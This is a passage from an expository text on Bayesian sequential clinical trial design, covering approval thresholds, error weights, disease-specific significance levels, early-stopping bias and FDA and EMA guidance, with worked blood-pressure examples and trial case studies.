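These counts depend on the prior. If the prior's standard deviation were 2.1 instead of 3.12, the 1.96 rule would approve only 200 drugs and reject about 300 of the 500 helpful ones. Approving every drug with a positive posterior mean would let through 71 harmful drugs instead of 49.

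### Comparing the thresholds on one chart

Adusumilli and Vemulapati plot the sponsor's two stopping boundaries against trial time, along with the cutoff for a conventional trial, 1.96/√t. At t ≈ 1.75, or about 530 participants, the conventional cutoff is 1.48 units, while the sequential approval threshold has just reached zero.

No sequential trial reaches t = 1.75 with a result of 1.48, which is far above the approval boundary, because its results would have crossed the boundary earlier and the trial would have stopped. In the trials still running at t = 1.75, the drug has done slightly worse than the control. If the posterior mean then rises back to zero, the regulator approves a drug with a z-statistic of zero.

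The curves are also not directly comparable, because the conventional cutoff applies to the observed difference and the sequential boundaries apply to the posterior mean, which the prior pulls towards zero. Late in the trial this hardly matters. At t = 1.75, for example, an observed difference of 1.48 is a posterior mean of 1.40. Early on it can reverse the comparison. After 30 participants, the conventional cutoff is an observed difference of 6.2 units, which is a posterior mean of only 3.1. The health service's boundary in the earlier example was a posterior mean of 3.9, so the 1.96 rule is easier to satisfy at that stage, even though its cutoff is the larger number.

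### A drug with no effect

The frequentist objection to the sponsor's design concerns drugs that do nothing. Under the 1.96 rule, such a drug wins approval 2.5% of the time, whatever anyone believed beforehand. Under the sponsor's design, with a prior mean of zero, it wins approval at least half the time. The proof uses the fact that the approval boundary is never further from zero than the rejection boundary:

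1. If the drug has no effect, every sequence of results is exactly as likely as its mirror image, in which each gain becomes an equally large loss. Because the prior mean is zero, the posterior mean in the mirror image is the same size with the opposite sign.
2. Take any trial that ends in rejection. Its posterior mean has fallen to the rejection boundary without first reaching the approval boundary.
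3. In the mirror image, the posterior mean has risen by the same distance. The approval boundary is no further away than that, so the mirror-image trial has reached it by then.
4. The mirror-image trial cannot have ended in rejection earlier. For that to happen, the original trial would have had to rise far enough to win approval first.
5. Every rejected trial is therefore matched by a different, equally likely trial that ends in approval. Approval is at least as probable as rejection.

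If the sponsor has any private benefit from approval, the probability of approval is above one half, because some trials and their mirror images both end in approval. In these trials, the evidence for the treatment falls without reaching the rejection boundary and then recovers.

In the earlier example, 800 of 1,000 candidate drugs do nothing and 200 work. Regulators would approve about 20 of the useless drugs under the 1.96 rule and at least 400 under the sponsor's design. Even if all 200 effective drugs passed, at least two thirds of approved drugs would not work, so a doctor would learn very little from an approval. Sachs, Price and Zettler (2024) quote the FDA's mission as ensuring that drugs are "safe and effective". A trial that ends with equal results in both arms has not shown that a drug is effective in any ordinary sense. Sponsors would probably also put forward more useless drugs,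 since they could expect to profit from them.

Bayesians usually reply that the type I error rate is the wrong measure, because it assumes that the drug does nothing, which nobody knows. Zhou and Ji write that subjective Bayesians prefer the probability of "regulator's regret", which is the chance that the drug has no benefit given the observed data. This is a reasonable defence of a rule that requires a posterior probability of at least 95%, but not of the sponsor's design, because a posterior mean of zero implies a 50% chance of regret.

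By the same mirror-image argument, applied to the whole prior, the sponsor's design approves at least 500 of the 1,000 drugs in the table. Half of the 1,000 are helpful, so the design must approve at least as many harmful drugs as it rejects helpful ones. Expected welfare is the same as for the fixed trial with a threshold of zero, but a larger share of the mistakes are approvals of harmful drugs.

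### When little is lost, and when more is

Adusumilli and Vemulapati offer a different defence. They use the earlier point about late ties to argue that the true effect is probably near zero, so a mistaken approval does little damage. The posterior at t = 1.75 supports this. Its standard deviation is 1.27 mmHg, so if its mean is zero, there is a 2.5% chance that the drug is worse than the control by more than 2.5 mmHg, and almost no chance that it is worse by 5 mmHg. Benefits of the same sizes are equally likely.

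This is a good answer as long as the effect on blood pressure is all that matters. It fails if taking the drug has other costs:

- **Price.** *The challenges of access to innovative medicines* gives the example of ataluren, which the European regulator approved conditionally without conclusive evidence that it worked. Later trials also failed to establish this, yet the drug was still on sale, at over €200,000 a year, when *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence* appeared.
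- **Side effects.** A drug can leave blood pressure unchanged and still cause dizziness or liver damage.
- **Displaced treatments.** If the control was a placebo, and patients give up an older drug that lowers blood pressure by 5 mmHg, then switching to a drug with no effect costs them 5 mmHg. If the control was the older drug itself, they lose nothing.

Suppose these costs are equivalent to 2 mmHg for every drug. Only 356 of the 1,000 candidates are then worth approving:

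| The regulator approves if | Approved | Approved but not worth it | Worth it but rejected | Net benefit per future patient (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z exceeds 1.96 | 275 | 15 | 96 | 1.17 |
| the posterior mean is positive | 500 | 151 | 7 | 1.05 |
| the posterior mean exceeds 2 mmHg | 349 | 42 | 49 | 1.21 |

When the costs exceed about 1.5 mmHg, a regulator who ignores them and approves on any positive posterior mean does worse than one who uses 1.96. The 1.5 mmHg figure is the average benefit of the drugs with z between 0 and 1.96. The Bayesian rule that includes the costs is still the best, but its advantage over 1.96 is small here. A regulator who cannot measure the costs but suspects they are usually substantial therefore has a fair reason to keep the 1.96 threshold.

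### Error weights that leave the decision unchanged

A regulator might also think that harming patients is worse than failing to help them. Adusumilli and Vemulapati appear to allow for this with a parameter α, between 0 and 1, that weights the two kinds of mistake. They prove that, for a given price λ on welfare, the stopping boundaries are the same for every α, and they present this as evidence that the design is robust.

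The proof is correct, but α does not do what its description suggests. The regulator's utility is αμ after approval and −(1 − α)μ after rejection. Subtracting the second from the first gives

αμ + (1 − α)μ = μ.

Approving is therefore better than rejecting by exactly μ, whatever α is. If α = 0.9 and a drug is 3 mmHg worse than the control, approving it is worth −2.7 and rejecting it is worth +0.3, so approving it is worse by 3. If the drug is 3 mmHg better, approving it is worth +2.7 and rejecting it is worth −0.3, so rejecting it is also worse by 3.

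α changes only the term −(1 − α)μ, which the regulator receives whether or not it approves the drug. The expected value of this term is the same under any stopping rule, so the boundaries do not depend on α. The theorem does not show that they would stay the same for a regulator who cared more about harm.

To represent such a regulator, multiply the harm by K when an approved drug is worse than the control, and leave benefits as they are. The regulator should then approve only if the expected benefit is at least K times the expected harm. With a normal posterior whose mean is u standard deviations above zero, these are proportional to

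benefit: φ(u) + uΦ(u)

harm: φ(u) − u(1 − Φ(u)).

Setting the ratio equal to K gives the smallest u that justifies approval. Under a flat prior, the posterior mean is the observed difference and its standard deviation is the standard error, so u is simply the z-statistic:

| Weight on harm (K) | z needed for approval | Type I error rate of a fixed trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.44 | 33% |
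| 10 | 0.90 | 18% |
| 50 | 1.49 | 7% |
| 208 | 1.96 | 2.5% |

The 1.96 rule is best when K is about 208. A regulator with that weight would consider approving one drug that raises blood pressure by 1 mmHg as bad as missing 208 drugs that each lower it by 1 mmHg. Few people would defend such a ratio for blood pressure. Price and side effects are more plausible justifications for a high threshold.

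Even a modest K of 10 changes the sequential design, because the regulator then needs a posterior mean at least 0.9 posterior standard deviations above zero. At t = 1.75 that is 1.15 mmHg, so the approval threshold cannot reach zero. The threshold reaches zero late in the trial only if harm and benefit count equally.

### Why the implied weight ranges from 3 to 280

The figure of 208 is much larger than the ratio of 3 that came out of the usual sample-size formula. Both describe the same 2.5% test. They differ in what they assume about drugs and about how mistakes should count:

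| Assumptions | Weight on mistaken approvals that makes the 2.5% test best |
|---|---|
| The effect is either zero or the target, with equal probability, and the trial has 90% power | 3 |
| Flat prior, with every mistake of the same kind equally bad | 39 |
| Calibrated prior, 300 participants, with mistakes counted by size | 156 |
| Flat prior, with mistakes counted by size | 208 |
| No prior, with the worst case for each kind of mistake made equal | 280 |

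The 39 comes from a loss that Zhou and Ji use to explain posterior thresholds. If approving a bad drug costs ξ₁ and missing a good one costs ξ₀, whatever the size of the effect, the regulator should approve when the probability that the drug works exceeds

ξ₁/(ξ₀ + ξ₁).

A threshold of 95% therefore implies a ratio of 19, and 97.5% implies 39. The ratio rises to 208 when mistakes are weighted by size. Most of the harmful drugs that reach z = 1.96 do only slight harm, so the regulator must weight small harms very heavily to justify rejecting a drug at that point.

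Under the calibrated prior, the weight also depends on the size of the trial. It is 59 with 50 participants, 156 with 300 and 190 with 1,000. A regulator with a fixed view of how bad harm is should therefore not use the same z threshold for trials of different sizes, unless its prior is flat.

The last row of the table extends Tetenov's calculation, which gave a ratio of 102 for a one-sided 5% test, to the 2.5% test. In a 300-participant trial, the 1.96 rule has its largest expected loss when a drug lowers blood pressure by about 2.8 mmHg. Regulators reject such a drug 62% of the time, for an expected loss of 1.8 mmHg per patient. Among harmful drugs, the largest expected loss is only 0.006 mmHg.

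Manski and Tetenov study an "empirical success" rule, which adopts whichever treatment did better in the trial. Its largest expected loss in the same trial is 0.3 mmHg, about a sixth of that under the 1.96 rule. The case for a lower threshold therefore doesn't depend on the calibrated prior, or on any prior, but it does depend on treating the new drug and the control symmetrically.

Adusumilli and Vemulapati doubt that any universal threshold on the posterior probability would be socially optimal either. They cite the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, which they say was authorised because the probability that its efficacy was above 30% exceeded 99.5%. By the formula above, a 99.5% threshold implies a ratio of 199. The 30% floor would also have ruled out a vaccine that was only slightly effective.

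### Significance levels for different diseases

If the right threshold depends on the losses, it should differ between a disease that kills most patients within a year and one that people live with for decades. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, estimate that the best type I error rate is between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer drugs, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer drugs.

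Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in a working paper with the same title. A drug either has no effect but causes side effects, or improves the outcome by an eighth of a standard deviation, with equal probability. Approving a useless drug costs c₁ per patient, and rejecting a good one costs c₂. They estimate both from a 2010 study of the burden of disease in the United States:

c₂ = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + number of people with the disease).

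Years lived with disability are weighted by severity, from 0 for full health to 1 for death. Applying the same formula to the adverse effects of medical treatment gives c₁ = 0.07, which is used for every disease.

The model also counts costs during the trial. If the drug is useless, every patient who receives it suffers the side effects. If the drug works, every extra patient in the trial delays it for everyone else. A computer then finds the trial size and the critical z-statistic that together minimise the expected cost. These are some of the results:

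| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Patients per arm | z needed for approval | Type I error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 0.59 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 0.97 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 1.40 | 8.1% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 1.64 | 5.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 2.22 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 2.25 | 1.2% |

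The best significance level is above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases analysed. The conventional test with 90% power would be right for a very mild and very rare disease, with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 people affected.

The severity of the disease is only part of the explanation for these levels. Let D be the target effect divided by the standard error. For a trial of a given size, the expected cost is lowest when the critical z-statistic is

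D/2 + log(c₁/c₂)/D.

For prostate cancer, D is 4.34, so the first term is 2.17 and the second adds only 0.08. The threshold is above 1.96 mainly because the trial is large. With only two possible effects, the regulator sets the threshold about halfway between them, and that midpoint is more standard errors from zero in a larger trial. In a 300-participant trial, the same losses would give a significance level of about 20% for prostate cancer. Regulators should therefore not apply the published levels to trials of other sizes.

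The model also seems to overstate the harm of missing a good drug. It sets this harm equal to the whole burden of the disease, as if the drug were a cure, although the assumed benefit is only an eighth of a standard deviation. If a pancreatic cancer drug removed a tenth of the burden, the best significance level in a trial of the same size would be about 8% instead of 28%. That is still more than three times the conventional level, so the main conclusion holds for the deadliest diseases, but not for many of the others.

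### How often regulators depart from the threshold

The FDA already approves some drugs that miss the standard. Craven (2023), in *Study*, reports on a review by James Johnston and colleagues of 210 drugs that the agency approved between 2018 and 2021. For 21 of them, at least one main outcome in a pivotal trial (one meant to support approval) was not significant. Those 21 drugs had 74 main outcomes in total, and 27 were not significant.

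In 13 of the 21 cases, the FDA pointed to success in another pivotal trial, so most of these approvals were less radical than they sound. Suppose one blood-pressure trial with 190 patients per arm finds a difference of 4 mmHg and a second finds 2 mmHg, giving z-statistics of 2.6 and 1.3. The second trial fails, but z for the combined data is about 2.8, higher than in either trial alone. A regulator who pools the evidence therefore has more reason to approve after the failed trial than before it. The FDA also cited secondary outcomes in 10 cases and, in 7, favourable analyses chosen after the data were in. These are weaker grounds, because a sponsor who looks at enough outcomes will usually find a favourable one.

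Japan's regulator has made similar decisions. According to *Impact of Japanese Subpopulation Data and Overall Survival in Pivotal Trials*, 7 of 165 cancer approvals came despite no significant improvement in overall survival, a main outcome of the trial. The regulator looked at other outcomes, such as the time before the cancer progressed, and checked that there was no clear trend towards shorter survival. It restricted the drug's use in four of the seven cases.

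In a study that the FDA helped to fund, Perrine Janiaud and colleagues searched 912 applications and found 22 drugs that the agency had first rejected over doubts about efficacy and later approved. Schneider (2021), in *Review highlights lack of consistency in FDA's 'close call' approvals*, reports that 15 of the sponsors supplied more data or new analyses and the other 7 supplied nothing new. In some cases the decision changed because a different division took over the review. None of the FDA's memos cited the reasoning behind an earlier approval. Endpoints News' *When efficacy is borderline* adds that division directors approved 8 of the drugs despite unresolved issues.

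This inconsistency is a drawback of handling welfare case by case. A published threshold for each disease, or an explicit prior and set of losses, would at least let sponsors and patients see why one borderline drug passed and another did not.

### Exondys 51 and Aduhelm

Two approvals attracted particular criticism. In September 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. MedCity News (2019) reports that the FDA approved it despite objections from its own reviewers and from an expert panel, which thought the data did not show that the drug worked.

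In June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced amyloid plaques in the brain. *US FDA approval of drugs not meeting pivotal trial primary outcomes (2018-2021)* (Wonder, 2023) notes that both pivotal trials had stopped for futility on their main outcome, a clinical rating of dementia. Three members of the FDA's advisory committee resigned in protest, and the agency soon changed the label to recommend the drug for a narrower group of patients.

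Urgent need can justify a lower threshold, which means accepting weaker evidence about the outcome that patients care about. With Aduhelm, the FDA instead accepted evidence about a different outcome, the removal of plaques. A very large z-statistic for plaque removal is little evidence of a benefit to memory unless removing plaques slows the disease, so the posterior for the clinical effect has to include doubt about that link.

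The disease-specific levels would not have helped much either, because the best level for Alzheimer's disease in Montazerhodjat and Lo's results is about 5%, which lowers the critical z-statistic only from 1.96 to 1.64. Price is a reason against lowering the threshold. According to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, Aduhelm initially cost $56,000 per patient per year, so even with no clinical effect it would have done substantial financial harm to whoever paid for it.

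### From two trials to one

The 1.96 threshold applies to a single trial, and for decades the FDA usually wanted two successful trials. A drug with no effect passes two independent trials with probability 0.025², or 1 in 1,600, equivalent to a single test at z = 3.2. The move to a single trial has therefore relaxed the standard far more than most proposals to change the significance level would. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average number of trials behind an approval fell from 3.41 in 2016 to 1.39 in 2024. By 2024, 69% of newly approved drugs relied on one trial.

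Two successes are also weaker evidence if the sponsor can keep trying. US law sets no minimum share of trials that must succeed. According to a legal analysis quoted in *Regulators, Pivotal Clinical Trials, and Drug Regulation in the Age of COVID-19*, a sponsor could in theory run trials one after another and stop once two were positive. This is the same problem as repeated looks at the data within one trial, except that each look adds a whole trial instead of a batch of patients.

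The FDA approved the antidepressant gepirone in 2023, although The People's Pharmacy reports that only 2 of its 12 short-term trials found a significant benefit. If a drug has no effect, the chance of at least two successes in 12 trials is 3.5%, compared with 1 in 1,600 when the sponsor runs only two. Gepirone may still work, since small trials often miss real effects. But a regulator who only counts successes ignores the ten failures, whereas a posterior based on all 12 trials would include them.

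## Running a Bayesian sequential trial and submitting it to a regulator

The boundaries calculated so far assume that each result arrives immediately and that the decision depends on a single outcome. Few drug trials meet these assumptions. A sponsor has to adapt the design to slow outcomes and a few scheduled interim analyses, collect enough safety data, and then persuade a regulator to accept a rule that looks different from the usual test.

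### Writing the protocol

The protocol must fix the prior, the timing and boundary of each analysis, the maximum sample size and the criterion for success before the first participant enrols. In its January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, the FDA advises sponsors to justify these choices and simulate how the trial would perform.

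Statisticians analyze the trial's real data with one prior, the analysis prior, and draw the true effects in simulated trials from another, the design prior, which can be more pessimistic. If the simulations still produce few wrong conclusions when the two priors differ, the regulator has less reason to worry about the analysis prior. The FDA warns that the prior matters most in small trials and at early interim analyses.

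A wrong guess about how much outcomes vary is also a problem. If the standard deviation for blood pressure is 20 mmHg instead of the assumed 15, each participant provides 44% less information, and a trial that follows the boundary for 15 makes more mistakes than planned.

Interim results normally go only to an independent committee, so that doctors and the sponsor do not change how they run the trial in response. A published stopping boundary reveals some of this information. If the health service's trial is still running after 300 participants, anyone who has read the protocol can work out that the posterior mean is within 1 mmHg of zero. Doctors may then lose interest in enrolling patients.

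### When results arrive late

Suppose the blood-pressure trial enrols 25 participants a month and measures each outcome after three months. At any moment, 75 people are in the "pipeline", meaning that they have enrolled but nobody knows their results. Ending enrolment does not recover the cost of treating them. The earlier design with a single look after 120 results shows how quickly the saving disappears:

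| Time until the outcome | Participants in the pipeline at the look | Average number enrolled | Saving over a fixed trial of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | a third |
| 3 months | 75 | 250 | a sixth |
| 6 months | 150 | 300 | none |

The pipeline participants' results still arrive before the final decision and improve it a little. The sponsor could also analyse the data earlier or enrol more slowly, though a slower trial delays a good drug.

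Chick, Forster and Pertile (2017), in *A Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Model of Sequential Experimentation with Delayed Response*, work out the best policy when outcomes are late. Their decision-maker resembles the health service, and the trial enrols patients in pairs, one on each treatment. It has up to three stages:

1. The trial enrols pairs but has no results yet, so the decision-maker learns nothing.
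2. Results arrive while enrolment continues. After each one, the decision-maker updates the posterior and decides whether to enrol another pair.
3. Enrolment ends. The decision-maker waits for the pipeline results, then adopts the new treatment if its expected benefit to future patients exceeds the cost of switching.

The decision to stop enrolling must allow for what the pipeline will reveal. If the prior and the results so far are worth n pairs, and u pairs are in the pipeline, the posterior mean will still move by a random amount with variance

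(σ²/n) × u/(n + u),

where σ² is the variance of the difference within a pair. A large pipeline is therefore a reason to stop enrolling sooner, because much of the information that a longer trial would provide is already on its way.

The best policy depends on the prior mean. If it is far from zero, no trial is worthwhile. If it is moderately far, the best choice can be a fixed trial small enough to finish enrolling before any results arrive. The trial should be sequential only if the prior mean is fairly close to zero. All three cases occur in an illustration by Chick and colleagues with a delay equivalent to 1,000 pairs. When they halved the delay, there was no longer a range in which a fixed trial was best.

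Chick and colleagues also applied the model to SIRIUS, a trial that compared drug-eluting stents with bare metal ones in 1,058 heart patients. Its investigators enrolled everyone in about seven months and measured outcomes after a year, so an early-stopping rule could not have reduced enrollment. Using the trial's cost and outcome data, Chick and colleagues allowed up to 2,000 pairs of patients and assumed that two million future patients would receive the selected stent. With a prior mean near zero, the sequential policy was worth about $20 million more than a trial of the original size, or only $10 per future patient, and about $10 million more than the best fixed-sample trial.

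The sequential policy did best where its average sample size was close to or above that of the fixed trials, because it could keep enrolling when the answer was unclear. Its gain therefore did not come from using fewer participants. Pipeline results reversed the provisional decision at most 3% of the time. Treating the variance as unknown reduced the gain slightly.

In *Cost-effective clinical trial design* (2021), Forster and colleagues applied the model to ProFHER, a British trial of 250 patients that compared a sling with surgery for a broken upper arm. The rule would have reduced the sample by about 14% and research spending by about 5%, and led to the same recommendation. When they resampled the trial's data, the rule reduced the sample by 38% on average, and its recommendation matched the original 92% of the time.

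### From a continuous boundary to planned looks

A trial with only two looks needs a lower cutoff at each look than the continuous boundary gives at the same point, as in the health service example. Copying the continuous boundary's values would make the trial too long.

Suppose the health service analyses the data after 100 participants and, if the trial continues, once more after 340. The continuous boundary at 100 is a posterior mean of 3.2 mmHg. Repeating the earlier calculation for a batch of 240, which costs 0.212 units, gives a cutoff of 1.2 mmHg. Using the continuous boundary instead of this cutoff would send 49% of trials to the second stage rather than 20%, adding 69 participants to the average trial.

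The remedy is to fix the schedule of looks first, then run the backward induction with stopping allowed only at those looks. Many health economists use value-of-information analysis to decide whether more research is worthwhile, but that analysis usually doesn't do this. Bregantini, Schmitt and Thijssen (2024) point out in *A Bayesian change-point detection approach to the economic evaluation of risky projects* that it implicitly treats the next sample as the last at every stage.

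The trial also needs a maximum size for its budget and hospital contract, and theory offers little help in choosing one. Chick and colleagues prove an upper limit on the length of the best sequential trial when there is no discounting, but in their own illustration it is about 100 billion pairs. Under a normal prior, setting a practical maximum does little harm, because the trials it cuts short are mostly those in which the two treatments are nearly equal.

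### Estimates after an early stop

A trial that stops early for success usually owes part of its result to luck. Take the design with a single look at 120 participants, with immediate outcomes, and suppose the drug truly lowers blood pressure by 2 mmHg more than the control. The trial stops at the look if the observed difference is more than 2.6 mmHg in either direction:

| How the trial ends | Share of trials | Average observed difference (mmHg) |
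|---|---|---|
| Stops at 120, drug ahead | 40.8% | 4.6 |
| Stops at 120, drug behind | 4.5% | −3.8 |
| Runs to 360 | 54.7% | 1.5 |

The average over all trials is 2.5 mmHg, about a quarter too high. Estimates from the trials that run to the end are too low on average, because the trials with the luckiest early results have already stopped. But if a reviewer pools every trial and weights each by its number of participants, the average is exactly 2.0 mmHg, the true effect. This follows from Wald's result that the expected total of the outcomes equals the true effect multiplied by the expected number of participants.

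Real trials that stopped early for benefit have tended to report large effects. *Randomized Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (Montori et al., 2005) reviewed 143 such trials and found a median relative risk of 0.53, so a typical treatment appeared to cut the risk of a bad outcome almost in half. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early with 424 completed trials on the same questions. Relative risks were 29% lower in the trials that stopped early, so if completed trials had a relative risk of 0.80, trials that stopped early would typically have one of about 0.57. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events and did not depend on whether a trial had a formal stopping rule.

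That comparison exaggerates the problem. In the blood-pressure example, trials that stopped early for success show an average effect of 4.6 mmHg, about three times the 1.5 mmHg in completed trials of the same drug. But the completed trials underestimate the effect, so leaving early-stopped trials out of a meta-analysis would make the drug look worse than it is. A doctor who reads only a famous trial that stopped early will still expect too much from the drug.

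Bayesians reply that the posterior mean already corrects the estimate. The calibrated prior has the same weight as data from 31 participants who showed no difference, so after n participants the posterior mean is the observed difference divided by 1 + 31/n. This divisor is about 2 after 30 participants, 1.26 after 120 and 1.10 after 300, and it does not depend on the stopping rule.

Across all drugs that stop for success at the interim look, the observed difference averages 6.6 mmHg and the true effect averages 5.3 mmHg. Dividing the observed difference by 1.26 removes this exaggeration on average. The corrected estimate is still too high for drugs whose true effect is 2 mmHg, averaging 3.7 mmHg, and it is too low for the best drugs. These errors cancel when averaged over the prior.

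They cancel only if the prior is right. If effects have a standard deviation of 2.1 units instead of 3.12, the correct divisor at 120 participants is 1.57, and the posterior means are about 25% too high. For trials with informative priors, the FDA suggests reporting the expected bias averaged over a prior. That figure is zero by construction when calculated with the analysis prior, so it is informative only if the sponsor uses a different prior.

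### Safety and secondary outcomes

The sponsor's design from the 2026 calibration averages 156 participants, of whom 78 take the drug. If the drug causes liver damage in 1 patient in 100, there is a 46% chance that none of the 78 will have it. In a fixed trial with 150 people on the drug, the chance of seeing no cases is still 22%, so neither trial is large enough to establish safety.

ICH's 1994 E1 guideline covers long-term drugs for conditions that are not life-threatening, including blood-pressure drugs. It recommends giving the drug to about 1,500 people in total, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. Not all of these people have to be in the efficacy trial, but if the sponsor must treat and follow them anyway, ending that trial early saves much less than $41,000 per participant.

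Secondary outcomes can require even more patients. Suppose 10% of control patients go to hospital during the trial and the drug halves that rate. Detecting the difference with 90% power takes about 580 patients per arm. A trial that stops based on blood pressure results after 156 participants provides almost no information about the drug's effect on hospitalization.

A sponsor can deal with this by setting a minimum size or by following participants after the efficacy decision. A minimum size also changes the calculation. If safety requires 300 participants regardless of the efficacy results, collecting efficacy data from them adds almost no cost, and the stopping rule matters only after the 300th.

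Follow-up is also difficult because control patients may want the new treatment once the trial has shown that it works. When they switch, the randomised comparison ends, which removes the best chance of detecting harms that take years to appear.

### Two trials with Bayesian stopping rules

CALGB 49907 tested whether capecitabine, a chemotherapy pill, was about as good as standard chemotherapy for women aged 65 or over with early breast cancer. Its Bayesian design allowed between 600 and 1,800 patients. Because relapses can take years, the stopping rule was based on the predicted results of longer follow-up. At the first look, with 600 patients, the probability that capecitabine would prove inferior exceeded the required level, and the trial closed with 633 patients.

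*Adjuvant Chemotherapy in Older Women with Early-Stage Breast Cancer* (Muss et al., 2009) reports the results after another year of follow-up. Patients on capecitabine relapsed or died at 2.09 times the rate of those on standard chemotherapy. After three years, 68% of the capecitabine group were alive without a relapse, compared with 85% of the standard group. Ten years later the investigators reported a much smaller difference. At ten years the figures were 50% and 56%, and the ratio was about 1.25. The ratio may have fallen partly because trials that stop early usually exaggerate the difference between treatments. Many of these women also died of other causes, which makes any two cancer treatments look more alike over time. The decision to stop still seems right, since capecitabine remained worse.

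The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine trial counted COVID-19 cases. With groups of equal size, a vaccine with no effect should have half of the cases in its group. An efficacy of 30% means 70 vaccine cases for every 100 placebo cases, a share of 41%. The prior for this share was centred on 41% and worth less than two cases, so the data dominated it almost immediately. At an interim look, success required a posterior probability above 99.5% that efficacy exceeded 30%. At the final analysis, the threshold was 98.6%. The protocol translated these into numbers of cases:

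| Total cases | Most vaccine-group cases allowed for success | Observed efficacy at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6 | 77% |
| 62 | 15 | 68% |
| 92 | 25 | 63% |
| 120 | 35 | 59% |
| 164 (final) | 53 | 52% |

The trial did not follow this schedule. The companies dropped the look at 32 cases after talking to the FDA, and cases were accumulating so fast that the first look came at 94. The final analysis had 170 cases, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. Efficacy was 95%, and no reasonable prior or threshold would have changed the decision.

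Stopping early under the sequential rule could save time but barely reduce enrolment, because about 44,000 people had enrolled by then. Safety requirements limited the time saved, because the FDA wanted a median of at least two months of follow-up after the last dose before emergency authorisation, however convincing the efficacy results were. After authorisation, Pfizer offered the vaccine to people in the placebo group, which gradually ended the randomised comparison.

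### What the FDA's draft Bayesian guidance allows

The usual Bayesian criterion for success in the FDA's draft is

Pr(μ > a) > c,

where a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit and c is the required probability. In the earlier trial with 20 patients per arm and a lead of 6.2 mmHg, the prior based on similar drugs and phase 2 gives a probability of about 97.5% that the drug beats the control. If the drug must beat the control by 2 mmHg to make up for its side effects, the probability falls to 90%.

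The FDA describes three ways to set these values:

- **Calibration to the type I error rate.** The sponsor sets a to zero in a trial meant to show superiority, then uses algebra or simulation to find the c that keeps false positives at 2.5% across all looks. The FDA considers this suitable when Bayesian methods serve to run a complex adaptive design or when the prior contains little information.
- **Direct interpretation.** If both sides accept the prior as an accurate summary of what they know, a posterior probability of 98% means a 2% chance that the drug does not work. They then decide whether 2% is small enough for this disease.
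- **Benefits, risks and losses.** The criterion can minimise expected loss, counting the harm from approving an ineffective drug and from rejecting an effective one. The loss can include side effects, the seriousness of the disease and the availability of other treatments.

The last approach is close to the decision theory behind the posterior-mean rule, and its presence in an FDA document is a real change. But the FDA gives no worked example and no values for the losses. Kert Viele, a statistician at a firm that designs Bayesian trials, cites one precedent in *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026* (2026). The AWARD-5 trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide used a utility function, which combined efficacy, safety and weight loss, to help choose the doses. Choosing doses is very different from deciding on approval.

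Viele says that most Bayesian trials at the FDA have used calibration so far. *On the Calibration of Bayesian Success Criteria and Operating Characteristics* (Yang, Wang and Yuan, 2026) calls choosing and calibrating success criteria the framework's "fundamental challenge". A sponsor who calibrates can stop early but gives up the lower approval threshold, which produced most of the gain to patients in the earlier comparison. A design that approves at a posterior mean of zero, when the drug has only an even chance of working, would have to rely on an agreed loss function and satisfy a law that requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness.

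Informative priors need the most justification. The FDA wants sponsors to search for unfavourable evidence as well as favourable, explain which sources they left out, and state how many patients the prior is equivalent to. The original blood-pressure prior counts as 36 patients, or 18 per arm. A sponsor can discount earlier data by giving each old patient less weight than a new one. At half weight, the prior counts as 9 patients per arm, and an observed difference of 2 mmHg after 20 patients per arm gives a posterior mean of 4.5 mmHg instead of 5.8. Other methods discount the earlier data more heavily when the new data differ from the old.

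The FDA has accepted such a prior. The phase 3 analysis of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection that the agency approved in 2022, formally included phase 2 data. The draft advises against measuring a prior's influence by how much it raises the type I error rate, because that calculation assumes an effect of zero, which the prior already makes unlikely. The draft also allows a sceptical prior in place of stricter thresholds at interim looks, the approach that Zhou and Ji advise against.

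Viele's main practical concern is fairness. Reviewers may hold different beliefs, so two sponsors with similar drugs could face different priors, and a new reviewer could reopen an agreement halfway through a trial. Industry has also asked for changes. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the trade association PhRMA fears that the paperwork could discourage sponsors from using noninformative priors. The guidance was still a draft in June 2026, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026).

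### Europe and the ICH guideline

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has been more cautious than the FDA. Its 2007 reflection paper on adaptive designs makes control of the type I error rate a minimum requirement for confirmatory trials. A sponsor who wants to use one trial for approval in both the US and the EU will therefore usually calibrate its Bayesian rule to control that rate, even if the FDA might accept a trial that doesn't.

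ICH is preparing a common guideline on adaptive trials, E20, and released a draft for public comment in June 2025. Under the draft, sponsors have to limit the chance of wrong conclusions, produce reliable estimates and protect the trial's integrity. They can use Bayesian methods within an adaptive design, but they still have to justify the design's error rates. This approach allows early stopping but leaves little room for replacing the 2.5% standard with expected welfare.

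### One pivotal trial and a movable threshold

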